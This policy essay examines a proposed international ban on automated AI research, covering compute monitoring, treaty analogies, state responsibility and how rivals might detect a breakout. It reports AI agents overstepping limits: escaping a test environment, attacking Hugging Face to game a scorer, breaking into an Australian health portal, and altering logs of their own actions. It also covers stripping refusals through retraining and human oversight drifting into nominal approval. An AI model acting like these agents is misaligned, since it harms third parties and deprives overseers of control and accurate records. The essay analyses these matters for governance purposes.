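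Both groups could be right, since a safeguard can be many times stronger than its rivals and still take little computation to remove. Retraining the largest protein model took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The draft treaty would let anyone use about 400 times that much without approval, so its inspectors would not notice the retraining. Retraining a leading developer's model would take more, because the computation needed rose with model size in these experiments.

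Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both retraining and passages supplied in the prompt.

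AI research would be harder to filter out than biology. A model can be good at law or physics without virology, but much of an AI researcher's work is ordinary programming, which customers want. If a developer removed every machine-learning paper, the model could still find a bug or compare two results. It could then look up the papers on the web, as the agents in the NeurIPS test were allowed to do.

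Even the protein experiments show some spillover. From the smallest model to the largest, models got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins still improved about 36% as much, presumably because other proteins follow some of the same rules. For the family of viruses that includes influenza, leaving viral proteins out of the training data made almost no difference. If ability can spread between kinds of protein, it will surely be hard to stop it from spreading between kinds of code.

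### Refusals, licences and monitoring

Developers can instead leave the ability in a model and train it to refuse AI research requests. Anthropic's strongest public model already has a similar restriction for customers. But research breaks down into requests that look harmless. A user who asks for faster matrix multiplication may be working on video games or a new language model. A filter strict enough to block the researcher would also block the game developer, and a bank that trains its own small models to detect fraud. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals with a little retraining.

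Licensed access allows finer distinctions. A laboratory could give vetted users the full model and everyone else a limited one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that makes this easier by confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. The technique would probably work poorly here, because a model is likely to use the same parameters to debug training code as to debug payment software.

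A more basic weakness of licences is that they restrict customers, while the red line is mainly about the developer, who keeps the full model. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In 12 interviews, researchers said that selling such a model would help a company's competitors. A company might therefore welcome a rule against selling automated AI researchers and keep using its own.

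Monitored limits on use can also apply to the developer. The model may have any ability, but inspectors check that nobody is using it to do AI research without supervision. They do not need to read every prompt, because AI research usually requires experiments, which use chips differently from ordinary programming. Scher and colleagues would first have inspectors determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They also want tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, which would allow more useful work with fewer inspections.

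This should work for large experiments but could easily miss small ones. The agents in the alignment study made about 150 attempts at a fault, each with half an hour of training, for a total of roughly 75 hours on one chip. A cluster of 16 similar chips, the largest the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do all that training in under five hours. Inspectors might still notice the agents themselves running in a monitored data centre, but they would have less chance of noticing agents that used an open model, which anyone can download and run privately.

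### Two treaties for dual-use technology

Governments have faced this problem before with chemicals and nuclear energy, which also have both peaceful and military uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store chlorine, even though it killed soldiers in the First World War. The convention also limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, across all permitted purposes.

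A similar rule for AI would be a line on conduct, so owning a model with research ability would be legal.

Chemical inspectors can compare a factory's stock with its sales, and a stock far larger than its customers need is suspicious. This check doesn't carry over to an AI model, because the same file can serve a million programmers and also run a large number of automated researchers. The closest equivalent to a stock that inspectors could measure is the chips running experiments. The forbidden purpose is also harder to distinguish from permitted work, since companies openly do AI research every day, and the dispute would be over how much of it they had left to machines.

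A rule that bans only some uses of a thing also leaves people with the means to break it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and could still legally own chlorine for uses other than weapons. The organisation that enforces the convention later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on civilians.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Uranium enrichment raises a problem much like spillover. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel of 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. The early steps take the most effort, so a country that enriches uranium to 5% for its power stations has already done roughly 70% of the work of making bomb material.

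Inspectors can manage this because uranium is a physical material they can weigh and seal. Fuel enriched to 5% cannot explode, and a state that wants a bomb must enrich it further, which takes time and may be visible. The owner of a programming model with research ability only has to give it different work. A thief can also copy a model and leave the original in place, so a correct inventory would not rule out theft. Even with uranium and plutonium, inspections depend on a state's continued consent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

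The nuclear approach should suit AI chips better than models, since chips are physical, expensive and countable. The treaty also promises states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest giving countries that join their agreement access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the halt might last decades. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, and point out that nuclear safety rules guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. MIRI's essay on MAIM also accepts that drawing the line earlier would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

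A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Delay is worth its cost if

r × L > B × T

where r is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, B is the benefit forgone each year and T is the length of the delay in years. If a ten-year delay reduces the chance by five percentage points, it is worthwhile when a catastrophe would cost more than 200 years of forgone benefits. Extinction would easily meet that condition. If the delay reduces the chance by only 0.01 points, the figure rises to 100,000 years, and the case depends on how much weight one gives to people in the distant future.

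People who oppose an early line mostly doubt that r is large. One of Field's interviewees worried that such a line could "handicap beneficial development". Another, who worked at a leading AI company, thought that reaching a threshold such as automated research might be "not that big of a deal". The ban would then have done harm without any benefit, and some of that harm could be serious, such as delaying a treatment that a better scientific assistant would have found sooner. Five participants preferred reporting and other forms of transparency to fixed limits. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

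Even very large gains in writing code have so far led to modest gains in finished software, which slightly strengthens the case for accepting delay. This evidence doesn't cover scientific assistants or cyber defence, where the benefits lost could be much larger. For cyber defence, the loss would also depend on whether attackers obeyed the same limits.

Safety research is the most awkward case for supporters of a halt. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is that the alignment field has years of demonstrated success. If a line on ability also bans AI systems that could help with alignment research, people will have to do the work more slowly themselves, and the halt will last longer. Scher and colleagues would accept this delay. They consider relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem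 and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

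## Whether a state can cross the line without meaning to

A government could keep its promises in good faith and still find that one of its companies has crossed the line. Whether this can happen by accident depends on which of three events counts as crossing it: a model acquires the ability to do human-level AI research, someone discovers that it has this ability, or someone uses it to run AI research at scale without people in control.

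These events may be months apart. Suppose a company finishes training a programming model in March. In June its staff notice that the model chooses experiments as well as they do, and in September the company sets ten thousand copies to work on the next model. The company crossed a line on ability in March, before anyone knew, and a line on conduct in September.

| Event | Can it happen unintentionally? | How |
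|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Yes, easily | Training aimed at programming overshoots, or new scaffolding improves an existing model |
| Discovery | Yes, and often late | A routine test, a customer or a foreign spy reveals the ability |
| Use at scale | Seldom for a company, more easily for its government | The company keeps quiet, people leave the process by small steps, or agents exceed their instructions |

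Discovering that a model has crossed the line matters most for blame. Before the discovery, a developer can truthfully say it did not know, but afterwards it is choosing to keep the model. A rule that punished only knowing violations would therefore give companies a reason to test late or not very hard. The owner might not be the first to find out, since a foreign intelligence service could steal a copy and discover the ability by building better scaffolding.

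### Acquiring the ability by accident

MIRI's 2025 essay on MAIM pointed out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, gives an example. It reports that a few days of testing had shown significant advances in an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model programs through many steps on its own. The night before publication, the company had concluded that it could not rule out its Critical level for cyber ability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help.

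OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In a trial led by experts, it also worked out how to take over a computer through a well-defended browser.

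OpenAI thus recognised that Astra had crossed the threshold only after building it, and took another 25 days to be sure. By then the company could tighten security, pause some work and limit who would get the model's full cyber ability, but even deleting Astra would not have changed the fact that it had been built.

The finding concerns cyber ability, and OpenAI's framework has a separate Critical level for AI research. It is also better evidence that OpenAI recognized the ability late than that it produced it by accident. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cyber ability since February, wanted them to help defenders, and had drawn up its framework in 2023 to prepare for such levels. Astra's coding and cyber skills did rise together, as we would expect from spillover, but a developer that wants both skills will usually train for both, which could produce the same pattern.

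Research ability would probably take longer to recognise than hacking ability. An attack on a computer either works or fails, often within hours, whereas Kirgis and colleagues had an agent work for six days on a single research question and then needed expert graders to judge its answer.

A developer can reduce the risk by aiming well below the line. If its forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, then

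chance of crossing = 1 − Φ(log₂(L/T) / s)

Here L is the line, T is the time horizon the developer aims for, and s is the developer's typical forecasting error, measured in doublings. Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The table uses the 40-hour line from the earlier example and assumes that forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two, so s = 1.

| Time horizon aimed for | Chance that one developer crosses | Chance that at least one of ten does |
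|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 34% | 98% |
| 20 hours | 16% | 82% |
| 10 hours | 2% | 21% |

Nobody has measured the real forecasting error. Developers that use similar methods would tend to be wrong at the same time, which would lower the figures in the last column. But a state with many developers is much more likely to cross the line than any one of them. A developer that aims for 10 hours also gives customers only a quarter of the time horizon the law allows.

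Better scaffolding can also push a finished model over the line, and someone other than the developer can write it. Suppose a programmer publishes a much better scaffold for an open model. Every country where people have downloaded the model could then cross a line on ability on the same day, even though none of their governments has done anything.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the investigations. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, some of which may be impossible to solve. The agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board without permission, and about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages on it. The agents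 broke out of their test environment, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers without properly solving the exercises. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also altered the records of their own actions.

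In a smaller incident in June, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and read parts of its internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend".

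Both incidents concern break-ins, not AI research, and neither account describes an agent trying to build a successor. But the agents' behaviour may carry over to research. They pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised, and at Hugging Face they did so in large numbers and hid it. Agents told to raise a new model's test score might likewise run forbidden experiments to reach that goal. The message board also suggests that testing one agent at a time can miss what a large group can do together.

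An intelligence recursion would require much more from the agents. They would need enough chips to train new models for months, and the developer would have to overlook the loss of those chips. A developer is less likely to overlook that than a break-in at another company, because the developer's own staff are waiting to use the chips.

Better training may also make such behaviour rarer. After the July attack, OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym exercises, with decoy targets that the agents were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, went after the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

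### When the developer and the government find out

Both incidents also show how long a company can remain unaware of what its own systems have done.

| | Hugging Face attack | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | Attack peaks 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI discloses it | 21 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence implicating its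 own agents. If a foreign government had asked about the attack on 17 July, OpenAI could have denied involvement in good faith.

The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in nearly eight weeks later, only after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI then waited another four weeks to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

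The government caused part of the delay. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and rated the incident as low impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September, exactly three months after the break-in. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it.

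A company that crossed a red line on AI research might take even longer to find out, because no victim would raise the alarm. It might easily miss a few stray runs among billions, but it could hardly fail to notice a fleet of models doing research for months. Its ignorance is therefore believable when a model has only acquired the ability, but much less believable once a fleet is doing research.

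A government can more easily be unaware of all three events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses the risks of developing and testing models inside a company. Unless the law requires companies to report such work, a head of state could sincerely tell a rival that no forbidden project exists.

### Whether anyone could start a recursion by accident

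If the line forbids running an intelligence recursion, a state seems much less likely to cross it by accident. A fleet of the size Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind would probably have to run for months or longer. Someone has to assign the chips, pay for the power and agree to train the next model as the fleet proposes. Developers also have reasons to run one on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI systems able to help make smarter ones could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. They also quote Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month.

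OpenAI's response to the July attack supports their view. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. A company with this much control over a large run is unlikely to start one without realising it.

However, if the speed-up from AI grows as smoothly as MIRI expects, a developer may never have to make the decision all at once. A company that uses thousands of agents for supervised research already has the agents and chips it would need for a recursion, and it trains new models on the results. Only the work people still do separates it from a recursion, and Anthropic's automation index suggests that this work is shrinking quickly.

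People can even drop out of the process without the rules changing. Suppose a laboratory requires a researcher to approve every experiment, and she spends eight hours a day doing so.

| Experiments proposed per day | Time to judge each one |
|---|---|
| 40 | 12 minutes |
| 400 | 72 seconds |
| 4,000 | 7 seconds |

In 12 minutes she can read the plan and turn down a bad idea, but in seven seconds she can read little more than the title. The company has only made its agents faster, while keeping her in the job and leaving its policy unchanged. Nobody planned the result, as they would in deliberate salami slicing, but it would look much the same to a rival.

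This drift could plausibly take a company from supervised research to research that people supervise in name only. Drift is a weaker excuse once the fleet has been running by itself for months, because managers would then know that people had stopped mattering to the research, even if they might be unable to name the day, and would be choosing to continue.

A government could also make the drift easier to see by limiting how many experiments one person may approve in a day. With a limit of 40, a laboratory that wanted to run 4,000 a day would have to employ 100 reviewers or knowingly break the rule.

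### What international law makes of intent

No treaty forbids human-level AI research, so a state would not break the law just by crossing a line its rival had merely announced. If states wrote the line into a treaty, the general rules of state responsibility would apply. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in its 2001 articles, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, with commentaries. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as a statement of customary law.

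Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The article does not mention intent. According to the International Law Commission, whether a breach requires intent, negligence or no fault depends on the obligation. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. But a state that promises to own no more than 100 missiles breaks that promise if it owns 101, even if it miscounted.

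A state can therefore breach a treaty without being at fault, and when this can happen depends on the treaty's wording. Suppose again that a programming model unexpectedly proves capable of human-level AI research.

| What the treaty requires | Has the state breached it? |
|---|---|
| The state may not possess such a model | Yes, at once, if the model is the state's own |
| The state may not knowingly run such a model unsupervised | No, unless it learns of the ability and then runs the model that way |
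| The state guarantees that no company on its territory has such a model | Yes, at once, however careful it was |
| The state must take all reasonable measures to stop companies from building such a model | Only if it was careless |

Most leading developers are private companies, and a private company's acts do not normally count as the state's. Under the articles, however, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law gives the company governmental authority and it is using that authority. It also counts if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

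Financial support alone does not make a state responsible for what a private group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The Court still did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because it had not been proved that the United States had effective control of the operations involved. By the same reasoning, a subsidy or a large software contract would not make a company's training run an act of the state, but an order to carry out the run probably would.

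A state can also become responsible for an act after others have committed it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. It held that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. A government that discovered a company's automated research fleet and kept it running as a national project would be in a similar position, even if the original crossing was an accident.

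State laboratories get less leeway, because the conduct of a state body counts as the state's even when the body exceeds its orders. A military laboratory that crossed the line against instructions would still put its government in breach. The articles do not mention AI agents, but a government would struggle to escape responsibility by blaming software its own laboratory was running.

Even when a company's act does not count as the state's, the state may have failed in its own duty to prevent it. Lawyers call the required care "due diligence". In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

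A state can sometimes be at fault even if it did not know of a risk. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the court said that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. The state must then use all means reasonably available, but it does not have to succeed. A 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining is closer to the case of an AI company, because it dealt with what governments owe when they sponsor private contractors. The judges read the duty to "ensure" that contractors obey the rules as a duty of due diligence, with a stricter standard for riskier activities.

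Under a red line on AI research, due diligence would probably require a government to make developers test their models and report what they find. The government would also need inspectors who could check the reports and the power to stop a training run. A government that had none of this in 2020 could have argued that nobody expected the danger. That argument would be much harder to make after the incidents of 2026, which showed how late a developer may learn what its own systems have done.

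A state could also plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. Spillover is unlikely to qualify, because MIRI published its warning in April 2025, and a state that lets companies train ever better programming models just below the line has arguably accepted the risk of crossing it. A state must also end a continuing breach, whether or not it was at fault.

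A frightened rival may pay little attention to these distinctions. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, which he thinks would have been "an international crisis". The same rules on private conduct would apply in both cases.

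Under MAIM, states would also sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat, whether or not its government was legally at fault. A government could lose a data centre to sabotage even if it had taken every reasonable measure and learned only that morning that a company had crossed the line.

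## Telling an accident from a secret breakout, and responding

A government that suspects a rival of crossing the red line has to judge from outside what is happening. The rival may only have a thriving software industry, or one of its companies may have crossed the line by accident. Or the state may be attempting a secret breakout, hoping to gain a decisive lead before anyone can react. Sabotage might stop a breakout, but mistakenly sabotaging a software company could start a war.

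### What a rival can see

Satellites can spot a large data centre and show roughly how much power it uses. Suppliers and shipping records show where AI chips go. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, and anyone can buy its released products. Spies may add internal messages or stolen code. Most of these clues have both harmless and alarming explanations.

| What a rival sees | Harmless explanation | Alarming explanation |
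|---|---|---|
| A very large order of AI chips | The company has more customers | It wants more automated researchers |
| Heavy power use day and night | Agents are working for customers | Agents are running experiments |
| Fewer job advertisements for engineers | AI writes the code | AI does the research |
| The best model is not on sale | Safety tests are still going on | The company is keeping it for a recursion |
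| Stolen records of agents editing training code | Leading developers all work this way | Nobody directs the agents any more |

A programming product and an automated research project look alike because they use the same methods. Reinforcement learning for a programming agent means running many copies of it on coding tasks, some of which will involve machine learning because customers need that too. An outsider who saw thousands of agents launching experiments could not easily tell whether they were being trained for customers or were designing the next model. If spillover is strong, agents trained for customers could also do the design work.

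Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such uncertainty is a critical weakness of MAIM. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage Chinese AI projects, but China is only about to launch a national cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

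He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Intelligence services also have to watch many companies at many sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than they can confirm it.

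Espionage would fill some of the gaps. But as Arnold points out, a spy who can check a rival's progress can also steal the secrets needed to catch up, so each side may refuse to tolerate the other's spying. A state might also spread false information to seem further behind than it is. Arnold suspects that spying is easier for China because security at Western laboratories is lax. The United States can at least examine the models that Chinese companies release openly, though these reveal little about how a company uses the models it keeps private.

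### How often an alarm is false

A signal that nearly always accompanies a breakout can still be wrong most of the time, because ordinary programmes are so much more common. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of rivals are breaking out, and that a signal, such as a huge unexplained order of chips, appears in 90% of breakouts and 30% of ordinary programmes. Then

chance that a signal means a breakout = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

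Here b is the share of rivals that are breaking out, h is how often a breakout produces the signal, and f is the false-alarm rate. The chance that a signal comes from a breakout is 0.045 / 0.33, or about 14%. If inspection cuts the false-alarm rate to 3% and still catches 90% of breakouts, that chance rises to 61%. The table shows the results for 1,000 programmes.

| | Signal alone | Signal plus inspection |
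|---|---|---|
| Breakouts that raise the alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary programmes that raise the alarm | 285 | About 29 |
| Breakouts that raise no alarm | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that an alarm means a breakout | 14% | 61% |

A state that sabotaged every programme with a signal would hit about six ordinary ones for each breakout. Even after inspection, roughly four in ten of its attacks would hit ordinary programmes. These proportions depend on how suspicious the state was to begin with, so two governments could read the same satellite picture very differently. If a state thought 20% of rivals were breaking out, the signal alone would mean a breakout 43% of the time, and inspection would raise this to 88%.

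Spillover raises the false-alarm rate because more ordinary programming projects start to resemble AI research. It also makes inspection harder. An accidental crossing counts as an ordinary programme in this example, but inspectors could not clear it by testing the model, because the model does have the forbidden ability. To get the false-alarm rate as low as 3%, they would also have to find out how the company uses the model.

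A 14% chance of a secret breakout does not rule out sabotage. Suppose the state can only attack or do nothing, and an attack would work. Attacking then makes sense if a missed breakout would do more than about 6.3 times as much harm as a mistaken attack (285 divided by 45). A government that fears permanent domination may well think it would. Arnold describes how this fear could reinforce itself, with each side considering an early attack because it expects the other to attack first. The numbers are a strong argument for inspecting before attacking, but a frightened government may not wait for an inspection.

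Making a missed breakout less harmful would help, because a state that expects to survive a rival's sudden lead can investigate before it responds. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Arnold credits them with identifying weaknesses beyond poor observation. Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. But if the lead would be as overwhelming as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, no preparation may be enough.

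### Buying time to find out

A state can wait for an inspection only if the breakout would take longer than the inspection does. Nuclear negotiators face the same problem. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months, so that other states would have time to respond. For AI, breakout time would run from the day a state starts breaking the rules to the day it has a decisive advantage:

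time left to act = breakout time − time to notice − time to confirm

Spillover shortens breakout time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state needs a year to turn a good programming model into a good researcher, and must then run a fleet of them for six months to gain a decisive lead. A rival that takes three months to notice and two to confirm has 13 months left to respond. If spillover has already made the programming model a good researcher, the breakout takes six months, and the rival has one month left. Inspectors on site might notice within a month and confirm in two more weeks, which would leave four and a half months.

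In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review methods that inspectors could use. They assume the cheater is a government with plenty of money and skill.

| Method | What it would do | How ready it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Show whether declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once, given physical access |
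| Location checks built into chips | Show roughly where each chip is | Needed new hardware and better protection against tampering |
| A register of what chips do, with some work re-run as a check | Show whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a secret training run | Needed a data centre that both sides trust |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Stop the groups from training a large model together | Needed only minor changes to existing technology |
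| Tamper-resistant processors attached to chips | Compare a chip's memory with the work its owner declares | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Check almost any claim | Had strong precedents |

Most of these methods would help a rival notice or confirm a breakout sooner. Limits on data flow could also slow the breakout itself, because the cheat would have to rewire a data centre before training there, possibly in front of cameras. Scher and Thiergart, for example, describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text a model writes for customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups.

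A fleet of automated researchers could still do a lot under such a limit, because they mostly produce text and code, and a small experiment fits easily within 128 chips. The limit would stop them from training a large successor, which is the step that worries rivals most. Interviews would cover part of what hardware checks miss, since employees know whether people still choose the experiments.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the few factories that make them rather than search for secret data centres. They worry that several modest sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, could together carry out a large training run. They think verification is feasible if governments are determined enough, but most methods need years of further development. Until then, more intrusive physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A state has to accept such access before a crisis, because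 inspectors who first arrive after an alarm have no earlier records to compare with what they find.

If states refuse inspections, deterrence depends on weak security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a system of sabotage threats is stable only while rivals can see much of each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and disrupt it. That range is narrow, and a company that has just discovered an unexpectedly capable model will want to tighten its security at once. A foreign intelligence service that suddenly loses its view of the project could mistake this responsible precaution for the start of a breakout.

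### From a question to coercion

A workable response would start with a query and escalate only if the answers are unsatisfactory, first to consultation, then to inspection, suspension of the model and finally coercion.

| Step | What the worried state asks for | What an honest state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An explanation, and the preservation of all records | Answer within days, even if only to say that it is still checking |
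| Consultation | A meeting of technical staff from both sides | Share enough evidence to settle what happened |
| Inspection | Access to chips, logs, staff and the model | Let inspectors test the model and trace its use |
| Suspension | An end to the model's use in AI research | Lock down the weights and stop training successors |
| Coercion | Compliance, under sanctions and then sabotage | Accept the earlier steps and so avoid this one |

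The early steps also produce evidence. The signal alone gave a 14% chance of a breakout. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of ordinary programmes would admit inspectors within two weeks but only 20% of breakouts would. The chance of a breakout then falls to about 4% if the state admits inspectors, even before they have looked at anything, and rises to 39% if it refuses. A refusal is therefore a good reason to press harder but still poor grounds for an attack, since companies have honest reasons to keep foreigners away from their most valuable secrets.

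A first denial should count for even less, because the state may believe it, just as OpenAI would have believed its own denial right after the Hugging Face attack. The state's actions once it has the facts are better evidence. After an accident, we would expect it to correct its earlier answer, keep the records and stop using the model for research. Altered logs, chips missing from the register, or a large training run split into pieces just below a legal limit would be hard to explain as accidents.

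Intent should affect how harshly other states treat the government, but it makes little difference to how dangerous the model is. Even a completely honest state might have to suspend a model it built by mistake. Perhaps the model could still serve customers under supervision, which would reduce the penalty for honesty. If companies lost the whole product as soon as they reported crossing the red line, they would learn not to report it.

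If a state really is breaking out, asking it questions first alerts it that someone has noticed, and it may hide the evidence or speed up. Each step therefore needs a deadline that fits the breakout time. If the worried state has only a month left, it cannot spend three weeks waiting for a reply to a letter.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) reviews the case for and against gradual pressure. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it. The possible attacks he lists go beyond peaceful steps, escalating from cyberattacks on training runs and data centres to deniable sabotage, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and the use of nuclear weapons.

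He notes that starting with small attacks can show where China's red lines are, even if nobody agreed on them beforehand. It also leaves time to negotiate an end to the crisis, and shows that China is serious without going straight from words to nuclear strikes.

Several of his other points count against gradual escalation. The United States might advance in steps too small to provoke a decisive response. It might also think China was bluffing, because many of China's past "final warnings" came to little. A limited attack could look more serious than China intended, since AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces. American leaders might fear that backing down would look weak. They could also move the work underground or spread it over many sites, although this would take time and money.

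Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one person's judgments, but they show why a government should not count on sabotage to stop a real breakout.

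Gradual escalation has another drawback if the company crossed the line by accident. Even a small cyberattack might destroy the logs that could clear the company, and it would give the company's government a good reason to refuse inspectors. A worried state should therefore finish asking questions and carrying out inspections before it tries even mild sabotage, unless it has strong evidence that time is running out.

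### Two small breaches

Arms control has dealt with slight breaches before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Weapons designers could not predict exactly how powerful an explosion would be, a problem much like the one AI developers face.

The two governments therefore agreed that both would make every effort to comply, and that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask to consult about them. President Gerald Ford's administration sent this understanding to the Senate with the treaty in 1976.

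A red line on AI research could copy the nuclear tolerance for small breaches. A developer that landed slightly over the line would have to report it and answer questions, but its government would not have broken the agreement. As in the nuclear case, the tolerance would need a limit on how often it applied, or developers would aim for the most it allowed.

The nuclear understanding worked less smoothly than its wording suggests. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the rock around the explosion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the American method overestimated the size of Soviet tests. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, with new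 rules for on-site measurement.

Two states need to agree on how large a breach was before they can forgive it as slight. AI tests are far from precise enough for that. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, so with similar evidence one government could call a breach slight while another called it enormous.

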